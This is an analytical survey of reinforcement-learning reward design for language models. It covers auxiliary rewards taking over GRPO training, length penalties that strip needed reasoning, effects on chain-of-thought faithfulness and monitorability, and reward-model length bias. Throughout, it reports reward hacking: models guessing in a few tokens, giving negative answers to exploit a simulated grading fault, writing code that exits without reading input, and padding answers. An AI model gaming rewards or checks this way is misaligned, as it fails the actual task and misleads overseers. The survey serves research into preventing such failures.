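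In the simulation from the last section, the primary action still became more likely at first. With starting probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45% for the null, auxiliary and primary actions, the advantages are +0.59 for the auxiliary action and +0.50 for the primary one, without dividing by the standard deviation. An action's update is proportional to its advantage times its probability, which gives 0.03 for the auxiliary action and 0.23 for the primary one. The primary action grows faster because the policy samples it nine times as often. But if the probabilities reach 0%, 5% and 95%, the advantages become +0.086 for the auxiliary action and −0.005 for the primary one. The null action no longer lowers the average reward, so the primary action's own occasional failures put it below average.

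The theorem assumes that the rewards are weighted equally, so it does not cover a reward with a low weight. It also assumes that each reward is 0 or 1, and it replaces each random update with the average over all possible groups. The analysis leaves out clipping and any penalty for drifting from the original model, and it gives each prompt separate probabilities.

The theorem also puts no limit on how many updates a takeover needs. From the starting point above, GRPO needed 10,235 updates to bring the auxiliary action to 99%. In another example, with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, it needed about a million. Li and colleagues trained their language models for only 500 steps, so they could not predict from the theorem alone whether a takeover would happen in that time. The theorem does suggest that a takeover will be faster when the primary task is harder, because the gap is then larger.

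### Takeovers in mathematics

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response, and tested them on 1,498 other problems. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. In one set of runs, the auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens. In another, it was 1 for any negative final answer, to simulate a fault in a grading program. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so a response could rarely earn both this reward and the primary one.

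| Model and training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: mean tokens | Negative answers: pass@4 | Negative answers: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 0.140 | 479 | 0.140 | 0.7% |
| 1.7B, correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.481 | 3.6% |
| 1.7B, equal weights | 0.138 | 9 | 0.026 | 99.9% |
| 1.7B, equal weights, no division | 0.174 | 29 | 0.036 | 100% |
| 1.7B, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.040 | 99.9% |
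| 4B, untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| 4B, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| 4B, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100% |
| 4B, equal weights, no division | 0.212 | 9 | 0.039 | 100% |
| 4B, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |

The rows marked "no division" use Dr. GRPO, and their results are close to those of ordinary GRPO, as the theory predicts for equal weights. A reward formula mathematically equivalent to the equal sum also gave almost the same results, so the equal-weight takeovers are probably not accidents of a single run.

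The reward for brevity left neither model worse than before training. The 1.7B model's pass@4 ended where it began, and the 4B model's nearly tripled. Although the trained models were guessing in nine tokens, their single-answer accuracy rose from 6.8% to 11.9% for the 1.7B model and from 4.9% to 20.7% for the 4B model. They missed the further gains that training on correctness alone would have produced. The reward for negative answers did more damage in absolute terms, leaving both models well below their starting points.

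When Li and colleagues trained models with equally weighted rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the models first shortened their responses and then switched to negative answers. By the end, all their responses were short and negative, and fewer than 2% were correct.

In another run, a program adjusted the brevity weight automatically, starting at half the weight of correctness and lowering it whenever more than half the responses were short. The weight fell to zero within about 20 steps after short responses became the majority, and training continued on correctness alone. Both models still ended with nine-token answers, with pass@4 scores of 0.140 and 0.222. The models kept making short guesses after brevity was no longer rewarded, which is strong evidence for the sampling loop. They had probably stopped sampling worked solutions, so the correctness reward had nothing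 better to reinforce.

### Takeovers in code

Li and colleagues added a large-input test to each coding problem and kept only problems whose reference solution took at least 10 milliseconds to run on it. A program earned a primary reward of 1 if it passed all tests. One auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do, and the other to programs that exited within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

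With equal weights and the 60-millisecond limit, the 1.7B model's pass@4 was 0.096, compared with 0.176 before training and 0.325 after training on correctness alone. Its programs ran for an average of 12 milliseconds, compared with 359 after training on correctness alone. In one example, the program printed a constant without reading its input. With the 3-millisecond limit, the model solved nothing, and 98% of its programs exited immediately. The 4B model's pass@4 was 0.593 after training on correctness alone, 0.350 with the 60-millisecond limit and 0.108 with the 3-millisecond limit.

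The 60-millisecond reward improved some of the 4B model's solutions but led the model to replace others with worthless programs. The share of its programs that were both correct and faster than the reference solution rose from 16.4% when it was trained on correctness alone to 20.1% with the 60-millisecond reward.

The reward for programs that exited within 3 milliseconds was unusually easy to earn from the start. Before any training, 64% of the 1.7B model's programs and 30% of the 4B model's exited that quickly, mostly because they were broken, so training only had to reinforce a common kind of failure.

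### Why a lower weight often fails

Li and colleagues varied the weight of the negative-answer reward between 0.1 and 0.5 on the 1.7B model. Smaller weights delayed the shift to negative answers, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%. Training on the correctness reward alone gave an accuracy of 31%.

With equal weights, the models earned more reward when the auxiliary reward took over than they would have earned from correct solutions. The 1.7B model's short guesses all met the length limit and were right 11.9% of the time, so their average total reward was (1.000 + 0.119)/2 = 0.56. The model trained only on correctness was right 31.0% of the time and met the limit 11.4% of the time, which would earn 0.21 under the same formula.

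At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the comparison reverses:

| Model and auxiliary reward, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total earned by the trained model | Total the correctness-only model would earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 4B, brevity | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 0.12 | 0.28 |

In all three cases, training ended with a policy that earned less combined reward than another policy the same model could reach with the same data and number of steps. The combined reward favoured correct solutions, so its weights cannot explain why the auxiliary rewards came to dominate.

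In an appendix, Li and colleagues explain how this can happen. They ran the three-action model with incompatible rewards (η = 0) and looked for the largest ratio of auxiliary to primary weight at which the primary action still won.

| Primary success rate ρ | No division by the standard deviation | GRPO, primary action more common at the start | GRPO, auxiliary action more common at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
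| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the division, the primary action wins if the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. With a primary weight of 0.9 and an auxiliary weight of 0.1, it wins on any prompt where it succeeds more than 11% of the time. Under GRPO, the primary action can still win at a higher ratio than this on easy prompts, but it needs a much lower one on hard prompts. An entry of 0 means that the auxiliary action won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001. At ρ = 0.2 or below, this happened even when the primary action was far more common at the start.

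Normalization cancels the auxiliary reward's weight in any group where no response earns the primary reward. Suppose half the responses attempt the primary task. If each attempt succeeds with probability ρ = 0.9, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain no success. If ρ = 0.2, 43% of them do. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so a single weight would have to be safe for the hardest ones. Li and colleagues conclude that no such weight exists if some prompts are hard enough.

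The training problems were very hard for the untrained models. The 1.7B model had a pass@4 of 0.140, which means it failed all four attempts on 86% of problems. At least 74% of its groups of eight responses would therefore have contained no right answer (0.86² = 0.74), as would at least 85% of the 4B model's groups. Early in training, a rare short response in such a group received a large positive advantage, whatever the weight on the length reward.

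This argument treats each prompt separately, so it predicts guessing only on problems that the model could not solve anyway and proper solutions on the rest. But language models use the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found interference between problems in models rewarded only for correctness. An update on one problem changes the probability of a solution to another in proportion to the overlap between their gradients. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the models solved fewer problems than before training when given 256 attempts at each. The paper did not study auxiliary rewards, so its result makes the spread of a short-answer habit plausible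 but does not demonstrate it.

With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the auxiliary reward, the 4B model did not come to favour negative answers, which shows that a low weight can sometimes keep an auxiliary reward from dominating. At the same weights, however, the brevity reward did dominate. Correctness training probably contributed to this, because shorter solutions were less likely to hit the 512-token limit. Under correctness alone, the share of the 4B model's responses below 200 tokens rose from 1% to 20%, while the share of negative answers rose only from 0.5% to 4%. Training on the combined reward therefore had many more short responses to reinforce. It is less clear why the 1.7B model came to favour negative answers. The 4B model might also have done so if the experiment had continued beyond 500 steps.

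### How much the tight length limit matters

The brevity results may partly reflect an unusually tight limit on response length. The untrained models averaged 479 and 497 tokens, just below the maximum of 512, so many responses must have run out of room before reaching an answer. This made the correctness reward artificially hard to earn. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training, solved 5% of the problems with a 512-token maximum, 54% with 4,096 tokens and 68% with 8,192.

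They therefore gave the 30B model 4,096 tokens and rewarded responses under 512. With equal weights, its median response length fell from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then recovered and fluctuated. Its final accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. The reward for negative answers was as destructive as before, but it took longer. Accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4%.

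Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on easier problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Before this training, the models already answered 50% and 55% of the problems correctly. With equal weights, the reward for negative answers reduced pass@4 from 0.811 to 0.081 for the smaller model and from 0.873 to 0.075 for the larger one. An incompatible reward can therefore take over without a tight token limit, a very hard task or a very small model.

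When the added reward was for brevity (fewer than 128 tokens), the outcome depended on the model. Trained on correctness alone, the 3B and 8B models both reached about 77% accuracy. When the two rewards had equal weight, the 3B model gave bare answers of a few tokens and its accuracy fell below 30%, while the 8B model learned to fit its reasoning into the limit and kept an accuracy of at least 55%. On the hard problems used for the Qwen models, the 3B model also ended up giving bare answers, but its accuracy was 17.2%, not far below the 20.1% it reached with correctness alone. Accuracy barely shows that the brevity reward has come to dominate when a model solves few problems either way.

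The larger models and the code experiments, which allowed 4,096 tokens, remove most of the concern about the 512-token limit for incompatible rewards, but only part of it for brevity. More importantly, all these runs gave the two rewards equal weight, so they don't show whether a reward with a low weight would also take over. Li and colleagues tested low weights only on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with the 512-token limit. The auxiliary rewards were also synthetic in every experiment, and a developer would be unlikely to reward negative answers except through a mistake in the grading program.

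### Milder effects with looser limits

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic length reward in *GDPO*. It gave 1 to mathematics responses of up to 4,000 tokens, where the limit was 8,000. They trained three models with equal weights for correctness and length. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dropped. The correctness reward then recovered, but under GRPO it began to decline again after 400 steps.

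The final models did not resort to guessing. One of them was a Qwen3-4B model, apparently the same one that Li and colleagues trained. GRPO reduced its accuracy from 94.6% to 93.9% on the MATH benchmark and from 63.7% to 54.6% on AIME, a much harder competition. Before training, 11% of its MATH responses and 71% of its AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens. In the theory's terms, compatibility was high on MATH and lower on AIME, which fits the prediction that an easy reward does more damage when fewer correct responses can also earn it.

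Liu and colleagues also found that moderate changes in weight had little effect. With DeepSeek-R1-7B under GRPO, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The training used dynamic sampling, which normally discards unanimous groups, so the cancellation in those groups is probably not the whole explanation.

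An easy reward can also go mostly to wrong answers when training doesn't use group normalization. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with PPO on mathematics problems in six languages. A correct answer earned 0.7, and reasoning in the requested language earned up to 0.3. Wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of the total reward.

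That share overstates the language reward's influence. The model had already learned to reason in the requested language more than 99% of the time, so the reward hardly distinguished one response from another. After a second phase, which rewarded language only in correct answers, accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 60.5% when only correctness was rewarded. But the correctness-only model reasoned in the requested language in only 9% of its responses to non-English problems, and mostly returned to English in the rest. Each result comes from a single run, but here the auxiliary reward preserved a useful behaviour with little or no loss of accuracy.

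### Finding out which reward is easier

Brevity is usually the easier reward to earn. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a method that adjusts weights during training according to how much each objective still has to improve. The weight for conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, while the weight for accuracy kept growing.

An auxiliary reward for format can be harder to earn than the main reward for correctness. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call external tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required layout. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still close to zero and rose only later. Liu and colleagues used the same task and found that the untrained 1.5B model followed the layout in fewer than 5% of its responses.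 The correctness reward also had a wider range (−3 to 3) than the format reward (0 to 1). When they removed the division by the standard deviation, the model learned to make correct calls but never learned the layout.

However, the untrained model's success rate does not reliably predict which reward training will favour. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave a right answer 6.8% of the time, a response under 200 tokens 2.4% of the time and a negative answer 0.7% of the time. Correctness was initially the easiest reward to earn, yet training favoured both of the others. Once the model learned to produce short or negative answers, it earned the auxiliary reward every time.

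## Length penalties that cut reasoning

The brevity reward in the last section gave a fixed amount to any response under a length limit. Most length penalties increase with the length of the response, and some apply only to correct answers. The formula determines how much reward a short wrong answer gets, and how much accuracy a model can lose before further shortening stops raising its reward.

### What each form pays for a wrong answer

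In the formulas below, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of tokens in the response. The simplest penalty is a cost per token:

R = c − λL

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compare three other forms. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) One is a group-relative penalty that Moonshot AI used for its model Kimi k1.5. Each response gets a length score that runs from 0.5 for the shortest in its group to −0.5 for the longest:

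ℓ_i = 0.5 − (L_i − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

A correct response earns 1 + βℓ_i, while a wrong one earns β·min(0, ℓ_i). A wrong response can therefore lose reward by being long but cannot gain any by being short.

A method called L1 writes a target length into each prompt and penalizes deviations in both directions:

R = c − α|L_target − L|

ThinkPrune uses truncation instead of a length term. It cuts off every response at a fixed limit and gives a reward of 1 if what remains contains the correct answer.

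Finally, a penalty can apply to correct answers only. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse this version:

R = c(1 − γL)

The table shows what three responses would earn under each form. The coefficients λ, α and γ are each 0.001, β is 1, the target is 300 tokens, and truncation happens at 250 tokens. The shortest response in the group has 20 tokens and the longest has 300.

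| Form | Right, 300 tokens | Wrong, 300 tokens | Wrong, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per token | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.02 |
| Group-relative | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Target length | 1.00 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Truncation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers only | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first two forms, a model that is going to fail scores higher if its answer is short. The group-relative penalty gives wrong answers no bonus for brevity, but if all eight answers are wrong, the longest ones still score below the rest, and group normalization magnifies that difference whatever the value of β. Truncation and the correct-only penalty give every wrong answer the same reward, so a group of wrong answers produces no pressure to shorten.

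The difference matters most on hard problems. Suppose that a worked attempt succeeds with probability p and takes L tokens, while a guess succeeds with probability q and takes l tokens. With a cost per token, the attempt earns more on average only if

p − q > λ(L − l)

With a penalty of 0.001 per token, an attempt that is 280 tokens longer has to raise the chance of success by 28 percentage points to offset the extra penalty. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time by working through it and 2% of the time by guessing, working earns an average reward of −0.20 and guessing earns 0. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, working earns 0.07 and guessing 0.02, so working through the problem remains the better policy.

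Some developers penalize only the tokens above a budget, but this does not remove the problem. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller that can end a model's reasoning. If the designers simply added an over-budget penalty to the correctness reward, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping on questions it had not yet solved. *HMPO* (2026) warns of the same kind of brevity hacking and therefore restricts its length reward to correct answers.

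### A penalty of 0.005 per token

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a per-token penalty as a baseline for their compression method. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO and the reward R = c − 0.005L, where c is correctness and L is length in tokens. They then measured it on four sets of arithmetic word problems: GSM8K (grade-school problems), GSM-Hard (harder), and SVAMP and MultiArith (both easier). The rewards in the table are calculated from the published accuracies and lengths, and leave out a separate penalty for drifting from the original model.

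| Test set | Accuracy, start → step 50 | Tokens, start → step 50 | Reward at start | Reward at step 30 | Reward at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.147 | 0.175 | 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.334 | −0.177 | −0.117 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.443 | 0.479 | 0.460 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.772 | 0.784 | 0.751 |

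On GSM8K, the model lost a third of its accuracy while its reward rose by 0.062. Shortening responses by 49 tokens added 0.245 to the reward, while losing 18.3 percentage points of accuracy subtracted only 0.183. The penalty coefficient looks small because it applies to a single token, but responses averaged 78.4 tokens at the start, so the average penalty was 0.39, more than a third of the reward for a correct answer.

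At least on GSM8K and GSM-Hard, the shorter, less accurate answers earned a higher combined reward. In the low-weight takeovers in the last section, by contrast, a model trained only on correctness would have earned more combined reward than the model that training produced.

The formula may even have favoured abandoning reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained another copy of Llama-3.2-1B to answer directly, and it solved 21.2% of the GSM8K problems. Reasoning therefore added about 33 percentage points of accuracy, worth 0.33 under the formula, but incurred a length penalty of 0.39. On GSM-Hard it added 10 points and the penalty was 0.49. On MultiArith, by contrast, it added 56 points and the penalty was only 0.21, so the formula favoured reasoning. These comparisons involve two separately trained models and ignore the few tokens that a direct answer needs, but the margins on GSM-Hard and MultiArith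 are large.

If the same coefficient had applied only to correct answers, reasoning would have earned a reward of about 0.33 on GSM8K and direct answering 0.21, assuming right and wrong answers have similar lengths. The problem therefore comes from combining this coefficient with a length penalty on wrong answers.

On SVAMP and MultiArith, the reward peaked around step 30 and then fell. The model kept shortening its answers to easy problems after this had stopped increasing the reward. It was probably generalizing from problems where the length penalty for reasoning exceeded the reward gained from it.

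### Reasoning that disappears as training continues

A length penalty can look successful for part of a training run. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile Team, 2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from recent clicks, purchases and other behaviour. The team scored each predicted query on how well it agreed with the logged query, how well the shopper's behaviour supported it, and a judge model's verdict. They then trained copies of the same starting model with different rewards.

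| Reward | Query quality | Serious failures | Responses with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality plus a fixed length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |

The last row describes the end of training. At an earlier checkpoint, the model with the length penalty had reached a quality of 72.8% with a median of 6 reasoning tokens. It nearly matched the quality of the model trained without a penalty while using a tenth of the reasoning. Further training removed the remaining reasoning, and quality fell below its starting point.

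The judge scored the penalized model higher than the model trained on quality alone for fluent expression (0.806 against 0.764), but much lower for grounding in the shopper's behaviour (0.388 against 0.762) and for logic (0.398 against 0.744). The penalized model had learned to write plausible search phrases that had little to do with the shopper. An evaluation based mainly on how natural the queries sounded would have missed the decline.

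The team also examined a stage when the reasoning had shrunk to one token. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11 percentage points, but replacing it with another token made almost no difference. The token evidently served as a signal to start the answer and contained no compressed reasoning.

A separate experiment suggests why a uniform penalty was harmful. When the researchers gave the model a full written rationale, the word overlap between its output and the shopper's real query rose by 0.023 in straightforward cases, by 0.085 when the shopper was likely to want something related to a purchase, and by 0.087 when the shopper's behaviour suggested several intentions. The rationale therefore helped nearly four times as much in the ambiguous cases, but a uniform penalty deducts the same amount per token in every case.

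Another version penalised only length above a fixed budget, and only when the query was good enough. Its quality reached 74.0%, with a median of 42 reasoning tokens. It introduced the budget and the quality condition together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Two faults in a penalty on correct answers

Restricting the penalty to correct answers removes the direct gain from failing quickly, but Peng and colleagues identify two remaining problems. They call the first the dilution of the length baseline. Take a group of G responses, of which n are right, and let L̄ be the average length of the right ones. Wrong answers earn 0, so the group's mean reward is (n/G)(1 − γL̄). Before any division by the standard deviation, a right answer of length L_i has the advantage

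A_i = (1 − n/G) − γ(L_i − (n/G)·L̄)

The second bracket compares the response's length with (n/G)·L̄, which is shorter than the average right answer whenever the group contains a wrong one. Suppose two of eight answers are right, both are 4,000 tokens long, and γ is 0.0001. The baseline is then 1,000 tokens, so the penalty lowers each right answer's advantage from 0.75 to 0.45, even though the two are equally long.

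This fault is milder than it first appears. For a right answer of average length, the formula simplifies to (1 − n/G)(1 − γL̄), which stays positive as long as the penalty is smaller than the reward. If all the right answers have the same length, dividing by the standard deviation also restores the advantage to its full size, because the group has only two different rewards.

The dilution changes the balance between the two rewards when lengths differ. With an average penalty of 0.4 among right answers, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6, while the differences between long and short right answers stay the same. Length then counts about 1.7 times as much relative to correctness as it would if the average penalty were zero.

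The second fault is that one coefficient applies to problems of different difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 1,683 tokens on GSM8K problems and 12,158 on AIME 2025 problems. A constant penalty per token is therefore about seven times as large for the longer responses. Peng and colleagues argue that this suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems and leaves redundancy on easy ones.

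Their results support only the first half of this claim. They trained that model and DeepScaleR, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, on 2,470 competition problems.

| Model and test set | Accuracy before | Correctness only | With length penalty | Tokens before | Tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 81.2% | 85.1% | 76.1% | 1,683 | 421 |
| DeepSeek, AIME 2025 | 21.9% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 12,158 | 10,160 |
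| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 86.9% | 87.2% | 77.2% | 1,700 | 224 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | 31.1% | 30.8% | 27.5% | 8,301 | 6,437 |

The penalty reduced accuracy on AIME compared with training on correctness alone, but the largest losses, of 9 and 10 percentage points, were on the easy grade-school problems, where responses shrank by 75% and 87%. This is probably because the model often solves an easy training problem in every attempt, and group normalization then cancels the penalty's coefficient. The correctness-only runs used a related algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the length penalty is not the only difference between the two columns.

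### Penalties that did little harm

Other experiments shortened responses with no loss of average accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, started from the same DeepSeek model. Their penalty applies only if a response is longer than the median correct response to the same problem, and grows with the relative excess:

P = λ(L − L_target) / L_target

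Their main method spreads this penalty over the reasoning steps, with most of it on steps that contribute little. For comparison, they also trained a model with a penalty on the response as a whole. The average length of its responses over six benchmarks fell from 9,988 tokens to 5,146, while average accuracy went from 42.3% to 42.6%.

Accuracy fell on some benchmarks, which the average does not show. It dropped from 83.4% to 79.5% on MATH-500 and from 23.3% to 21.9% on AIME 2025, but rose from 26.7% to 29.8% on AIME 2024 and from 33.2% to 35.6% on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. The AIME sets are small, so changes of this size on them could easily be noise.

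The starting model is a lenient baseline because it had not received this reinforcement learning. Training the same model on correctness alone raised its average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.1% on the four benchmarks that Peng and colleagues used, and also shortened its responses by 8%. In *Stepwise Penalization*, the closest run without a length penalty added a reward for useful steps and reached 45.7% with 6,613 tokens. The penalty on whole responses may therefore have prevented a gain of about three points.

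The plain penalty that Jayabahu and Adeleke tested had a much smaller effect on length. It cut the average length of reasoning by 5.9%. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, well within their reported sampling error of about four points. The median response grew from about 4,100 tokens to 4,414, so the whole reduction in average length came from unusually long responses.

Much of it came from the 6.6% of responses in which the model seemed to settle on an answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. In those responses, the text after that point shrank from 6,369 tokens to 2,289. This comparison rests on only 44 and 45 responses, but it shows that a penalty can remove reasoning that leads to wrong answers.

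The model could have cut far more of its reasoning. Its confidence in an answer typically settled after about 1,650 tokens, but the same responses had a median length of about 3,700. On the researchers' development problems, stopping each response at the best point would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. The penalty was harmless partly because it left most of the excess reasoning uncut.

### What separates harmless from harmful penalties

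Slack, the reasoning a model could omit and still be right, explains much of the difference. The 1B Llama model began with 78 tokens for a problem that takes several steps, while the DeepSeek models began with thousands. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures slack by the correlation between length and correctness within a group. A negative correlation means that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, so the model probably has room to shorten. If correct answers tend to be longer, a length penalty is likely to remove reasoning the model needs.

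In experiments with length penalties, the correlation between response length and correctness started negative and rose towards zero as the penalties removed the excess length that had made them safe. This correlation is only a rough guide, because a failed attempt may be long as a result of going wrong, and cutting it short would save tokens without making it correct.

The number of training steps matters, especially for penalties without a natural end point. Truncation stops shortening responses once they fit within the limit, but a group-relative penalty continues to favour shorter ones, because every group whose lengths vary has a shortest and a longest response. A target set at the median length of correct responses also keeps shortening them, because the median falls as the responses shrink.

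*Implicit Compression Regularization* compares a group-relative penalty with one based on fixed length bounds. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B tokens | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 9,250 | 68.4% | 8,809 |
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 5,998 | 69.5% | 5,689 |
| Penalty with fixed bounds | 67.6% | 4,311 | 66.3% | 4,712 |
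| Group-relative penalty | 64.4% | 3,967 | 60.3% | 2,993 |

Training on correctness alone removed about 35% of the tokens and raised accuracy. Both penalties shortened responses further but lowered accuracy, and the group-relative penalty had the largest effect on both. Short responses can be more accurate than this, however. A third method, which reinforces the shortest correct answer in each group, brought Qwen3-4B to 4,716 tokens with 71.3% accuracy. The penalty with fixed bounds produced responses of nearly the same length, but with accuracy five points lower.

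Difficulty alone does not reliably predict where a length penalty will reduce accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, the group-relative penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 64.4% to 54.6%, but on GSM8K only from 95.7% to 94.8%. Peng and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their 1.5B models. After training, the larger model still wrote 513 tokens per GSM8K problem, while the smaller ones wrote 421 and 224 and probably needed more written reasoning. How much reasoning a model can drop without losing accuracy depends on how hard the problem is for that model.

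Coefficients from different formulas can be compared only after multiplying them by the lengths involved. A penalty of 0.005 per token subtracts 0.39 from the reward for a 78-token response but would subtract 50 for a 10,000-token one. With λ = 1, the relative penalty in *Stepwise Penalization* subtracts 0.2 when a response is 20% longer than the target, whether the excess is 20 tokens or 2,000. When every response in a group is correct, the group-relative penalty makes the rewards for the shortest and longest responses differ by the full β, even if their lengths differ by only ten tokens.

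When Wang, Deng and colleagues kept the same penalty formula but raised its coefficient from 0.5 to 1 and then 2, responses shortened faster and the model lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. A developer can estimate this risk in advance by comparing the penalty on a typical response with the accuracy that reasoning adds. The GSM8K calculation above needed only the accuracy with and without reasoning and the average response length.

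### Whether shorter reasoning is harder to read

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its answer, so shortening that reasoning can affect more than accuracy. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition problems, using truncation, target lengths and the group-relative penalty. They then tested two properties of the reasoning on other tasks.

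For the first, faithfulness, they asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a question similar to one it had already answered. The predictors made one attempt without seeing the model's original reasoning and another with it. If their accuracy is a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provided. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Target lengths cut Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and its score from 38.4% to around 21%. But the group-relative penalty cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

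Most of the decline came from less consistent answers. Changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in how often a model repeated its most common answer, and at only 0.46 with changes in length. In one task, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes from patient records. Before length training, it answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After training with a target length, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half of samples for those with prediabetic levels and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed from that reasoning.

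The second property, monitorability, is whether a reader of the reasoning can detect an improper influence. The researchers added hints to the prompts, such as a user's political leanings or a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain diagnosis. A separate model, given only the reasoning, judged whether the hint had affected the answer. The trained models' reasoning mentioned such influences about as often as the original models' did, and a mention may take only a sentence. Monitorability declined mainly under very heavy compression, and the decline depended on the share of the reasoning that training had removed. A model with longer reasoning than another could therefore be harder to monitor if training had removed a larger share of its reasoning.

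## Rewards that make answers longer without making them better

The length penalties in the last section shortened responses, sometimes by removing reasoning the model needed. Training can also cause verbosity hacking, in which a model earns reward by adding length that does not improve its answers. Sometimes the designer rewarded length on purpose. Responses can also grow when the reward formula has no length term, because a learned reward model gives long answers higher scores or because the loss function treats long and short responses differently.

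### Length preferences in reward models

A reward model gives each answer a score r, and training on people's choices between pairs of answers adjusts the scores so that the formula

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

fits the recorded choices. The data do not include the reasons for those choices. If longer answers win more often, length helps to predict the winner, and it is much easier to detect than accuracy or clarity.

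Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of training against such reward models came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions with human ratings), Stack (technical questions with preferences based on upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with preferences generated by a language model). They grouped responses by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Any gain within a bucket must come from something other than length, and the rest of the gain comes from responses moving to longer buckets.

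| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Mean tokens, before → after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training fell into the same buckets. In a second run, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the average at 120 tokens, but length still explained about 85% of the gain. Stack's high figure is partly an artefact, since its answers were already close to the length limit.

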